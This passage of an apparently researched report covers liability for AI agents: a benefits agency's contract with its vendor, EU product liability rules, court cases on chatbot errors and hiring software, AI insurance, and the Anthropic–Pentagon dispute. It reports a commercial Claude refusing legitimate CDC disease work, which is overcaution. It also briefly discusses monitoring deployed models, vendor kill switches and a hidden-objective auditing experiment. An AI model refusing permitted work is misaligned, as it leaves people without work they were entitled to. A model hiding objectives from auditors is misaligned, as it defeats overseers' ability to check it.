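Claimants should not bear the cost of a faulty update, because they can do almost nothing to prevent it. The developer can improve the model but may not know that anyone uses it to apply the agency's income rules. It is less clear how to divide the loss between the integrator and the agency, since the integrator can make a fault less likely and the agency can shorten it.

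Suppose the chance of a fault like this one is 10% a year, and the integrator can reduce it to 2% by testing every update, at a cost of €30,000 a year. Some faults would still get through testing because they appear only with live data. The agency can pay €50,000 a year for its daily sample of 20 claims decided by hand. When the agent wrongly refuses 2% of claims, the second such refusal appears in that sample after five working days on average. If the agency stops the agent then, the loss is €0.8 million instead of €4.8 million.

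| Precautions | Yearly cost of precautions | Expected yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €480,000 | €480,000 |
| Agency's daily sample | €50,000 | €80,000 | €130,000 |
| Vendor's tests | €30,000 | €96,000 | €126,000 |
| Both | €80,000 | €16,000 | €96,000 |

Combined losses are lowest when the vendor tests and the agency samples. But a vendor that owes nothing for wrongful refusals saves no money by testing, and an agency that can recover its whole loss saves none by sampling. Either rule therefore encourages only one precaution, which costs the two sides together about €30,000 a year more than if they took both.

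With these numbers, a cap of one year's fees gives the vendor a reason to test and the agency a reason to sample. The vendor would still owe €0.8 million for a five-day fault, so testing saves it €64,000 a year, about twice the cost of the tests. The agency would bear €3.6 million of a 30-day fault. Even when the vendor tests, sampling saves the agency €72,000 a year, more than the sample costs. Under a cap of three years' fees, the agency would bear only €1.2 million of a 30-day fault, and sampling would save it only €24,000 a year.

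So a higher cap protects the agency's budget but weakens its financial reason to look for faults. A public body has other reasons to look, including its legal duties to claimants, but a finance department that has to cut €50,000 may cut the sampling because the vendor would pay for most of the damage. The result depends on invented probabilities. If the vendor's tests were less effective, sampling would be worth paying for even under the higher cap.

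The parties can avoid this trade-off by dividing the loss according to who controlled its cause. The vendor would pay for the first five working days of a fault on its side, whether or not the agency had carried out its daily sample. It would pay for later days, up to the higher cap, only if the agency had done so. An agency that sampled every day but by bad luck missed the fault would recover €3.6 million for the 30-day fault, while one that skipped the sample would recover €0.8 million. Courts in many countries already reduce damages when a party fails to limit its own loss, but it is easier to prove that an agency sampled 20 claims a day than that it took "reasonable care".

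| Cause of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| The integrator's instructions, tools or code | Vendor, up to the cap |
| A new version of the developer's model | Vendor, up to the cap, because it chose the developer and could have tested the version |
| Wrong figures in the agency's payroll database | Agency |
| A restart by the agency without the agreed tests | Agency, for losses after the restart |
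| Unknown | Half each, or the vendor alone if it failed to keep the required logs |

Vendors will probably resist the second row because they don't control the developer. But the agency has even less control over the developer, and the vendor can test each new version before using it or keep another developer's model ready. A fair exception would cover changes the developer makes without notice, if the vendor was running its weekly tests and reported the problem promptly.

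### Vendors' case for caps

Vendors have a strong argument, based on price, against paying for every mistake. At the ordinary error rate of one in 1,000, the agent wrongly refuses 500 people a year, which costs €2 million at €4,000 each. The vendor's entire fee is €1.2 million. To cover every mistake, it would have to raise its fee from €2.40 to at least €6.40 per claim, and the agency would in effect pay for the compensation itself. The agency already bears the cost of caseworkers' mistakes. So the vendor should be liable for errors above the warranted rate, and the agency should budget for the rest.

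Developers add that they can't price uses they don't know about. One customer may use a model to write birthday invitations and another may use it to refuse benefits, at the same price per word. This defence is reasonable for a developer whose standard terms the customer accepted online, but much weaker for the integrator, which built the agent to decide benefit claims and could estimate the cost of an error before bidding.

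Losses that hit many customers at once are harder to cover. A car insurer can pay for crashes because most of its customers don't crash on the same day, but a faulty update can affect every customer that receives it. If the integrator served 20 agencies of this size, its annual revenue would be €24 million and the 30-day fault would cost its customers €96 million. With caps of one year's fees, the integrator would owe a full year's revenue. With caps of three years' fees, it would owe €72 million and probably go bankrupt, so each agency might recover less than it was owed.

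Before paying for a higher cap, the agency should therefore check whether the vendor could pay that much, by reading its accounts and asking for a parent company's guarantee or proof of insurance. It should also work out what the higher cap is worth. If the chance of a 30-day fault is 2% a year, raising the cap from €1.2 million to €3.6 million is worth €48,000 a year, or 4% of the fee. The daily sample costs about the same and also saves a thousand people from wrongful refusal if such a fault occurs, so the agency should pay for the sample first.

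The contract can also reduce the risk to every customer by requiring staged releases. For the first five days, the vendor would send 5% of the agency's claims, or 100 a day, to the new version. If the update wrongly refused 2% of them, it would affect two people a day instead of 40. Adding the 7% of claims that are normally refused gives about nine refusals a day, which one caseworker could check in three hours before the letters went out.

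## Claims by injured people, binding law and insurance

Caps and indemnities divide a loss between the benefits agency and its vendor, but they don't bind a claimant who was refused benefits, because the claimant is not a party to the contract. The two organisations cannot use it to remove or reduce the claimant's claim. If the law makes both responsible for the same harm, the claimant can usually sue either or both for the full amount, but can collect it only once. The contract then determines only whether the agency or the vendor must reimburse the other.

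Suppose a court orders the agency to pay a claimant €2,800, and the contract makes the integrator responsible for faults in its code. The agency has to pay the claimant first and then ask the integrator for the money. If the claimant sues the integrator instead, the integrator normally can't use its liability cap as a defence. France is a partial exception, because its highest civil court ruled in July 2024 that outsiders who base their claim on a breach of contract must accept the liability limits in that contract, so a claimant there would do better to rely on a statute.

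### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were careful, and it expressly counts software as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered, so the rules still apply if the agent is hosted in the cloud.

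The integrator would be the manufacturer of the benefits agent. The model developer could also be liable if a defect in its model made the agent defective. Each liable party would owe an injured person the full amount, even if a third party, such as an agency that ignored a warning, had contributed to the damage. Article 15 prevents a contract from limiting or excluding that liability towards the injured person.

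The directive covers only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes; and loss of data not used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't cover lost money as such. A claimant who falls behind on rent after a wrongful refusal therefore has no claim under it. A claimant who developed diagnosed depression might have one, but would have to persuade a court that an agent that miscounts salaries lacks the "safety" a person is entitled to expect. The directive matters far more for an AI system that recommends insulin doses.

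Where it does apply, it makes a case against a software company much easier to prove:

1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the company fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
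4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or its link to the damage, once the injured person has shown that it is likely.
5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging equipment. A vendor may later want detailed logs for its own defence, even if it resisted them to save money.

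A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. This defence doesn't cover software updates under the manufacturer's control or a failure to supply updates needed for safety, so the integrator could not use it for the faulty March update. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the integrator's product or in the integrator's instructions to the developer, so the two companies may dispute what the same log shows.

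An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue usually expires ten years after the product reached the market. Those periods are a reason to keep evidence for a system that could injure people longer than the one year suggested for the benefits agent's tool calls.

Companies can still agree on reimbursement among themselves, but this does not change the injured person's claim. For example, an integrator may waive its right to recover from a small software supplier whose component caused the damage.

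### How many countries are ready

Member states must have their national laws in place by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes the situation in late summer, and digitalhandwerk.rocks' *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) covers Germany and Austria up to 4 December.

| Position in late summer 2026 | Member states | Later news |
|---|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania | |
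| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden | Germany adopted its law on 8 October |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania | Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but had no government bill by 4 December |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | |

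If a country misses the deadline for putting an EU directive into national law, its older law stays in force. An injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Courts must interpret the existing national law in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows. Someone who loses out because of the delay may have a claim against the state.

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An agent that the agency started using in October would probably stay under the old rules, at least until someone modified it substantially.

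National laws will also differ in some details. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals word the "excessive difficulties" test less strictly, which could help claimants there. Finland will hold manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. A vendor that sells the same agent in several countries may therefore face different liability in each.

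### What the refused claimant can use instead

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have eased claims under national fault rules, which cover more kinds of loss. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for its return. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. The Act does little for the refused claimant, however, because regulators enforce its duties and it creates no right to compensation.

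Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers financial or other damage from a breach of the regulation a right to claim compensation. The agency is responsible because it decides why and how the agent processes claimants' data. The integrator is liable only if it broke the duties that the regulation places on processors or departed from the agency's lawful instructions. If both are responsible, each owes the injured person the full amount, and whichever pays can recover the other's share.

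The claimant has to prove a breach, such as inaccurate processing or an unlawful automated refusal, and a resulting loss. The agency can't necessarily avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a caseworker sign whatever the agent recommends. In a December 2023 ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

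National law may also allow a claim against the public body, though many countries require proof of fault. The claimant will probably appeal first, which can restore the benefit but often won't pay for the damage done in the meantime.

### Blaming the AI

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website wrote that customers could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out discounts after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

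The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Moffatt had kept a screenshot, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision didn't deal with whoever had supplied the chatbot. Whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier depended on the contract between them.

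The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but German courts have since reached similar results, holding companies responsible for what their systems published. Two weeks later, the regional court in Kiel held a business-information service liable for a false entry about a company's finances, although software had produced it without human involvement. In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg provisionally barred xAI from repeating a false statement that its chatbot Grok had posted about Campact, a campaign group.

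Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore covers both vendors and customers, and its wording seems broad enough for a customer suing its own vendor to rely on it too.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable automatically. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the claim, and defendants can dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or blame another company. If the benefits agency were in California, the integrator could blame the agency's payroll data, and the agency could blame the integrator's code.

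### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be liable for decisions that its customers formally make. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform from 2017 and got none of them. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

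US laws against employment discrimination cover employers and their agents (people or companies that act on an employer's behalf). In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, even if software performs that function. Lin rejected another of Mobley's theories, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

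Lin put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyers. A vendor sells a tool that it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know this. If vendors could not be liable as agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a strong argument for holding the vendor liable, since a customer often can't see how a model ranks people.

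The order held only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. It dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants join the age claim. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday.

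More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated, or whether Workday in fact acted as the employers' agent.

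Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that didn't. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age, but the data Workday handed over contain no ages.

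A contract can't settle this question in advance. A clause saying that "the customer makes all decisions" may be evidence, but Lin looked at the function that the employers had allegedly handed over. Good records could settle much of the factual dispute if they show whether the AI scored each person, which features were on and whether a human changed the result. Testing for age discrimination also requires lawful access to people's ages.

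A vendor may ask the customer to indemnify it against discrimination claims. The customer could reasonably accept this for claims caused by settings it chose, but not for those caused by a ranking model it can't inspect.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

A company that loses one of these cases may not have insurance for it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, released exclusions for generative AI that insurers could adopt from January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for defamation and similar harms.

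These exclusions matter little for a wrongly refused benefit, because general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses. The integrator would instead claim on its professional indemnity policy (called errors and omissions cover in the US), which covers mistakes in its services. The US insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion for these policies and for directors' liability policies. It excludes claims arising from almost any use, development or deployment of AI, which would leave an integrator whose only product is an AI agent with very little cover.

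Some insurers sell policies for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when a system performs worse than expected. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy could cover losses from a faulty update, but it may not pay for errors within the expected rate, which the agency has to budget for anyway.

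Insurers need to estimate how often a system fails, so they ask for much of what a careful customer asks for. Armilla evaluates a system before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, links its cover to an audit against its own standard for AI agents, which includes logging and outside testing. Applicants can expect questions about human review, updates and who can stop the system. They have to answer accurately, because an insurer may refuse to pay if the applicant described a review that never took place.

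The contract can also create liabilities that the vendor's policy doesn't cover. Many liability policies exclude promises that go beyond what the law would require anyway. If the integrator warrants an error rate of one in 1,000 and also promises to pay for every refusal above it, its insurer may treat that payment as a business risk the integrator chose to take. The agency should ask for the insurer's written confirmation that the policy covers the warranty and the indemnity.

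### When the vendor cannot pay

An indemnity is only a promise to pay. If the integrator goes bankrupt, the agency usually ranks as an unsecured creditor and may receive a few cents for each euro it is owed, but it still has to pay claimants in full. An injured person who relies on the Product Liability Directive has a similar problem, because the directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies but doesn't require them to.

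Insurance helps only if the policy covers the loss in question and applies at the relevant time. Vendors often provide a certificate of insurance, which shows that a policy existed on a certain date but may not list its exclusions, so the agency should read the policy itself. It should also check whether the policy's limit applies to each claim or to the whole year. If the limit is yearly, 20 agencies that receive the same faulty update may all have to share it.

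Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the mistake happened. A vendor that cancels its policy at the end of the contract may therefore have no cover if a claimant sues two years later. The contract should require the vendor to keep equivalent cover for several years after the contract ends and to warn the agency before that cover lapses. Reed Smith, in its advice on product liability, also tells companies to check which countries a policy covers and whether it matches the indemnities in their contracts.

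### One claimant's case

Suppose the March update leads the agent to refuse a claimant with two part-time jobs. She appeals, and a caseworker finds that the agent counted one salary twice. The agency pays the benefit it owed, but by then she has rent arrears and a bill from her landlord's lawyer. She asks the agency for compensation, relying on the GDPR and on national law about mistakes by public bodies, which she can do without knowing who built the agent.

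The agency should notify its insurer, if it has one, before it offers an injured person money. Liability policies commonly forbid the policyholder to admit fault or settle without the insurer's consent. But the agency's incident procedure requires it to write to everyone affected within five working days. The agency should therefore get the insurer to approve the procedure and a standard letter when it buys the policy. Many public bodies have no liability insurance and pay claims from their own budgets.

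After paying her, the agency sends the integrator the log of her claim and asks for reimbursement under the indemnity. The log shows that the payroll database returned the correct figures, so the fault was on the integrator's side. The integrator owes the agency the full amount if hers is one of the first claims, but nothing more if earlier claims have used up the cap, in which case the agency bears the loss. An insurer that had paid on the agency's behalf would normally take over its claim against the integrator, subject to the same cap.

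The integrator passes the claim to its own insurer, which checks the policy's exclusions, the date of the notice and whether the integrator ran the tests it described in its application. If the insurer refuses to pay, the integrator has to pay the claim itself. It can try to recover the money from the model developer, but the developer never promised accurate outputs.

She could also sue the integrator directly if she can show that it broke a legal duty it owed her. The cap would not limit what she recovers, so the integrator could have to pay claimants directly after already paying the agency the maximum. It would then probably ask the agency for the excess. The contract should state whether these direct payments count towards the cap, because otherwise the two sides will argue about it while she waits to be paid.

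## Military and other sensitive operations

A benefits claimant can appeal, ask for her record and go to court because the benefits agency works in the open. A military customer can keep secret even the fact that it used an AI system. Its vendor may be unable to see what the system does, and people harmed by the system may never learn that software was involved. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the contract has to provide much of the oversight that regulators provide elsewhere. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested how much of that oversight a contract can provide.

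### The $200 million contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides dispute little of it.

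The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude made for national-security customers, under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The policy permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon officials knew about these limits when they gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

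In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Pentagon a different reason for each limit. He said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where an error could kill soldiers or civilians. On surveillance, he argued that the law predates AI. US agencies can lawfully buy location data from commercial brokers, but human analysts could never read much of it. A model could use the same data to profile millions of people legally.

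The Pentagon's main argument was that an elected government should make decisions about military operations because it, unlike a supplier, is accountable for them. Hegseth therefore described the limits as a "veto power" over operational decisions. The wording of the limits gives that argument some force, because an officer who wants to search purchased data on 10,000 phones can't easily tell whether that counts as "mass" surveillance, and may have to find out during an emergency.

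On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised on 3 March. The Pentagon then gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

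### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, justified the designation in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation.

Two incidents added to this fear. Michael reported that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time for permission to cross one of the red lines. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role, and Lin read the exchange as an offer to allow exceptions. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the question to Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic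 suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

Anthropic's staff gave sworn evidence that the company has no further access to a finished model once it hands it over, so it can't read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The usage policy is therefore only a promise by the customer. The government did not rebut this evidence, and by the summer it had largely dropped the claim about secret access.

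Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) acknowledged that the company does influence the model before delivery. For example, in 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Safeguards in that version had treated legitimate work on disease as dangerous, without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Anthropic and its partners had to fix the problem afterwards.

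In its April *Order* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the question of a real-time kill switch at the May hearing and asked about the next model, which the Pentagon would need within months.

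Anthropic's answer was that cloud companies and the Pentagon test every new version before approving it. Such testing guards against clumsy changes, but only weakly against subtle ones. In the hidden-objective experiment described earlier, the only team that failed was the one limited to querying the model. The Pentagon's worry therefore has some technical basis, but it applies equally to every other developer of closed models. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" systems.

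### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had made the designations under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Lin set aside one designation on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct the statute covers | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may manipulate how a product works |
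| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models | Removed the main reason for the designation | Did not settle the matter, since the Pentagon will need new versions |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk through a list of actions, from "sabotage" to "otherwise manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to control skilfully. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what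 Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority then addressed the lack of a kill switch. It reasoned that even if Anthropic can't change a model already in use, it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The statute also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures. Anthropic had proposed some, such as cancelling its contracts or excluding Claude only from projects connected to weapons or surveillance. The majority held that he could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Declining to buy from Anthropic would not alone have removed Claude from other companies' products, but the Pentagon could have addressed that with a flow-down clause listing the models its contractors must avoid.

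Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding verbs, which describe hostile and deceptive acts, and concluded that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use. She also noted that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

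Her objection is to the weakest part of the majority's reasoning. Every developer decides during training what its model will refuse, including developers that accept "all lawful uses". If shaping a model in advance counts as manipulating it, every vendor is a potential risk, and the only difference between the vendors the Secretary designates and the rest is whether he trusts them. The majority is still right that a vendor's power lies in future versions of its model, whether or not the statute covers that power.

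The two courts also disagreed about motive. In the extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for two years and acted only when the negotiations failed. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had just threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the response, but it doesn't explain why the response went so far beyond buying another product. Lin's evidence is stronger on that point.

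The rulings can both stand, because the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. But the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

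Former service secretaries, retired officers and CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, filed briefs supporting Anthropic. CCIA fears that ordinary licence terms now look like hostile acts. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute supported the Pentagon, objecting in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know that a tool they plan around will work, even if the vendor means well.

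The appeals ruling means that a US vendor that insists on a limit can lose more than the sale. The ruling also affects customers with no military ties. If the benefits agency's integrator also sold its agent to a Pentagon contractor, it might remove Claude from every customer's version to avoid maintaining two versions.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It published extracts from the contract and, after criticism, announced additional wording in early March.

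| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Uses permitted by the government version of its usage policy | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The system may not independently direct weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through purchased personal data |
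| Where the model runs | Partners' platforms, without access for Anthropic | In the cloud only, with safety filters that OpenAI runs |
| Vendor's staff | No view of the customer's use | Cleared OpenAI employees involved in the deployment |

OpenAI's weapons term depends on rules that the Pentagon largely writes for itself. The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban such weapons. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if they change later. That would be useful, but a drafter who wants this result should state it in a separate sentence and attach the rules as an annex. The word "intentional" in the surveillance term also matters, because an agency can collect a great deal about Americans while looking for someone else.

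OpenAI accepted weaker wording than Anthropic wanted but kept more practical control. If it runs the filters, it can in principle block a request, which Anthropic could not do with a deployed model. The Pentagon therefore seems to have cared more about a vendor's claimed right to refuse than about its technical ability to do so. In an internal memo that Lin's order quotes from a press report, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Neither company has published its full contract, so outsiders can't check how much the filters block or who may change them.

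### GSA's version of the demand

The dispute extended to civilian purchasing in the same month. GSA's March draft included a licence for any lawful purpose and a ban on policy-based refusals, which would have had much the same effect on civilian contracts as Hegseth's January order.

GSA narrowed the licence in June. It is less clear what happened to the ban, so a vendor that relies on refusals for safety should check the final wording in GSA's memo.

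According to the D.C. Circuit, the vendor's power comes from training the model, but even the March ban did not require retraining. A government that wanted complete obedience from a model would need the right to retrain it, or enough alternatives that it could reject models that refuse too much. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the dispute exposed a conflicted Pentagon strategy on acquiring rights in AI systems. The right to keep and modify a copy of the model would have addressed much of Michael's memo, though developers of leading closed models rarely sell that right.

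### What an isolated network takes away

An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so data enters and leaves only when someone carries it across. Isolation protects secrets, but it also removes most of the controls a vendor would normally use.

The vendor can't check that the customer keeps its promises. If a government office had used Claude to profile Americans, Anthropic would probably have heard about it only through a leak or from a contractor. When an Anthropic executive asked about an operation, the question became part of the government's case against the company. A contract could prevent that by naming a cleared official on each side to handle such questions, and by stating that asking a question is neither a breach nor a threat to withdraw.

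Auditors need clearance before they can start work. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, so an auditor that applied on the day it signed a two-year contract might have six months left for the audit. The customer usually decides who gets a clearance and can revoke it later, so an auditor that wants to keep working there has some reason to avoid displeasing the customer.

The logs are secret too, and a court may be unable to use them. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies and the Pentagon were in a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft. The Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from ruling on an apparently valid defence, it should generally leave both sides as they were before the suit. A vendor that sued over forbidden use could face the same obstacle, because the proof would be in the classified log.

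Stopping a system suddenly can itself be dangerous. If troops rely on it to sort incoming reports, they may miss an attack while it is off. This problem arose when Hegseth declared Anthropic a threat to national security and, in the same post, required it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic argued in court that nobody can call a risk urgent and also tolerate it for half a year. That is a good procedural argument, but removing a tool overnight from units that depend on it may be more dangerous than leaving it in place while they switch.

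The vendor still has influence over training and updates. If it withholds the next model, an old one on an isolated network keeps working but falls behind opponents' newer systems. A fair compromise could be for the vendor to give up any right to interrupt a deployed model but keep the right to withhold the next version, with 180 days' notice, if a cleared inspector found a serious breach. That would remove the fear of interference during an operation. It might not satisfy the D.C. Circuit's majority, who could still treat a refusal to supply as denying the system's function.

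### The same limits in a power grid

Some of these difficulties come from network isolation and others from military secrecy. Comparison with a power grid helps to separate the two, because grid control systems also often run on closed networks. Suppose a grid operator uses an AI system to warn of overloaded lines and propose which to switch off.

| | Military network | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
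| Vendor's view of use | None | None live, but the operator can hand over records later |
| Inspectors | Need security clearance | Need background checks, and a regulator can usually demand entry |
| Logs | Classified | Confidential, but investigators can read them after a blackout |
| A sudden stop | Can expose troops to attack | Can leave operators blind to an overload |
| An old model | Loses value as opponents adapt | Stays useful until the grid changes |
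| Who judges misuse | Largely the customer itself | Regulators and courts |

Isolation causes the same trouble in both settings, but the grid operator can work around most of it. It can copy its logs onto a disk for the vendor every month and test updates on a simulator before installing them. Harder problems arise when the customer also controls what outsiders may know and interprets the law it promises to obey.

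Stopping safely is difficult for both. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without alerting the operators. Computer staff learned that a server had gone down but didn't tell the operators that their alarms had stopped. For more than an hour, the operators believed the grid was working normally. Less than two hours after the software failed, a chain of line failures cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

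A second check also failed. At the regional organisation that oversaw the grid, an analyst had turned off a monitoring tool's automatic runs to fix a fault, then forgotten to turn them back on.

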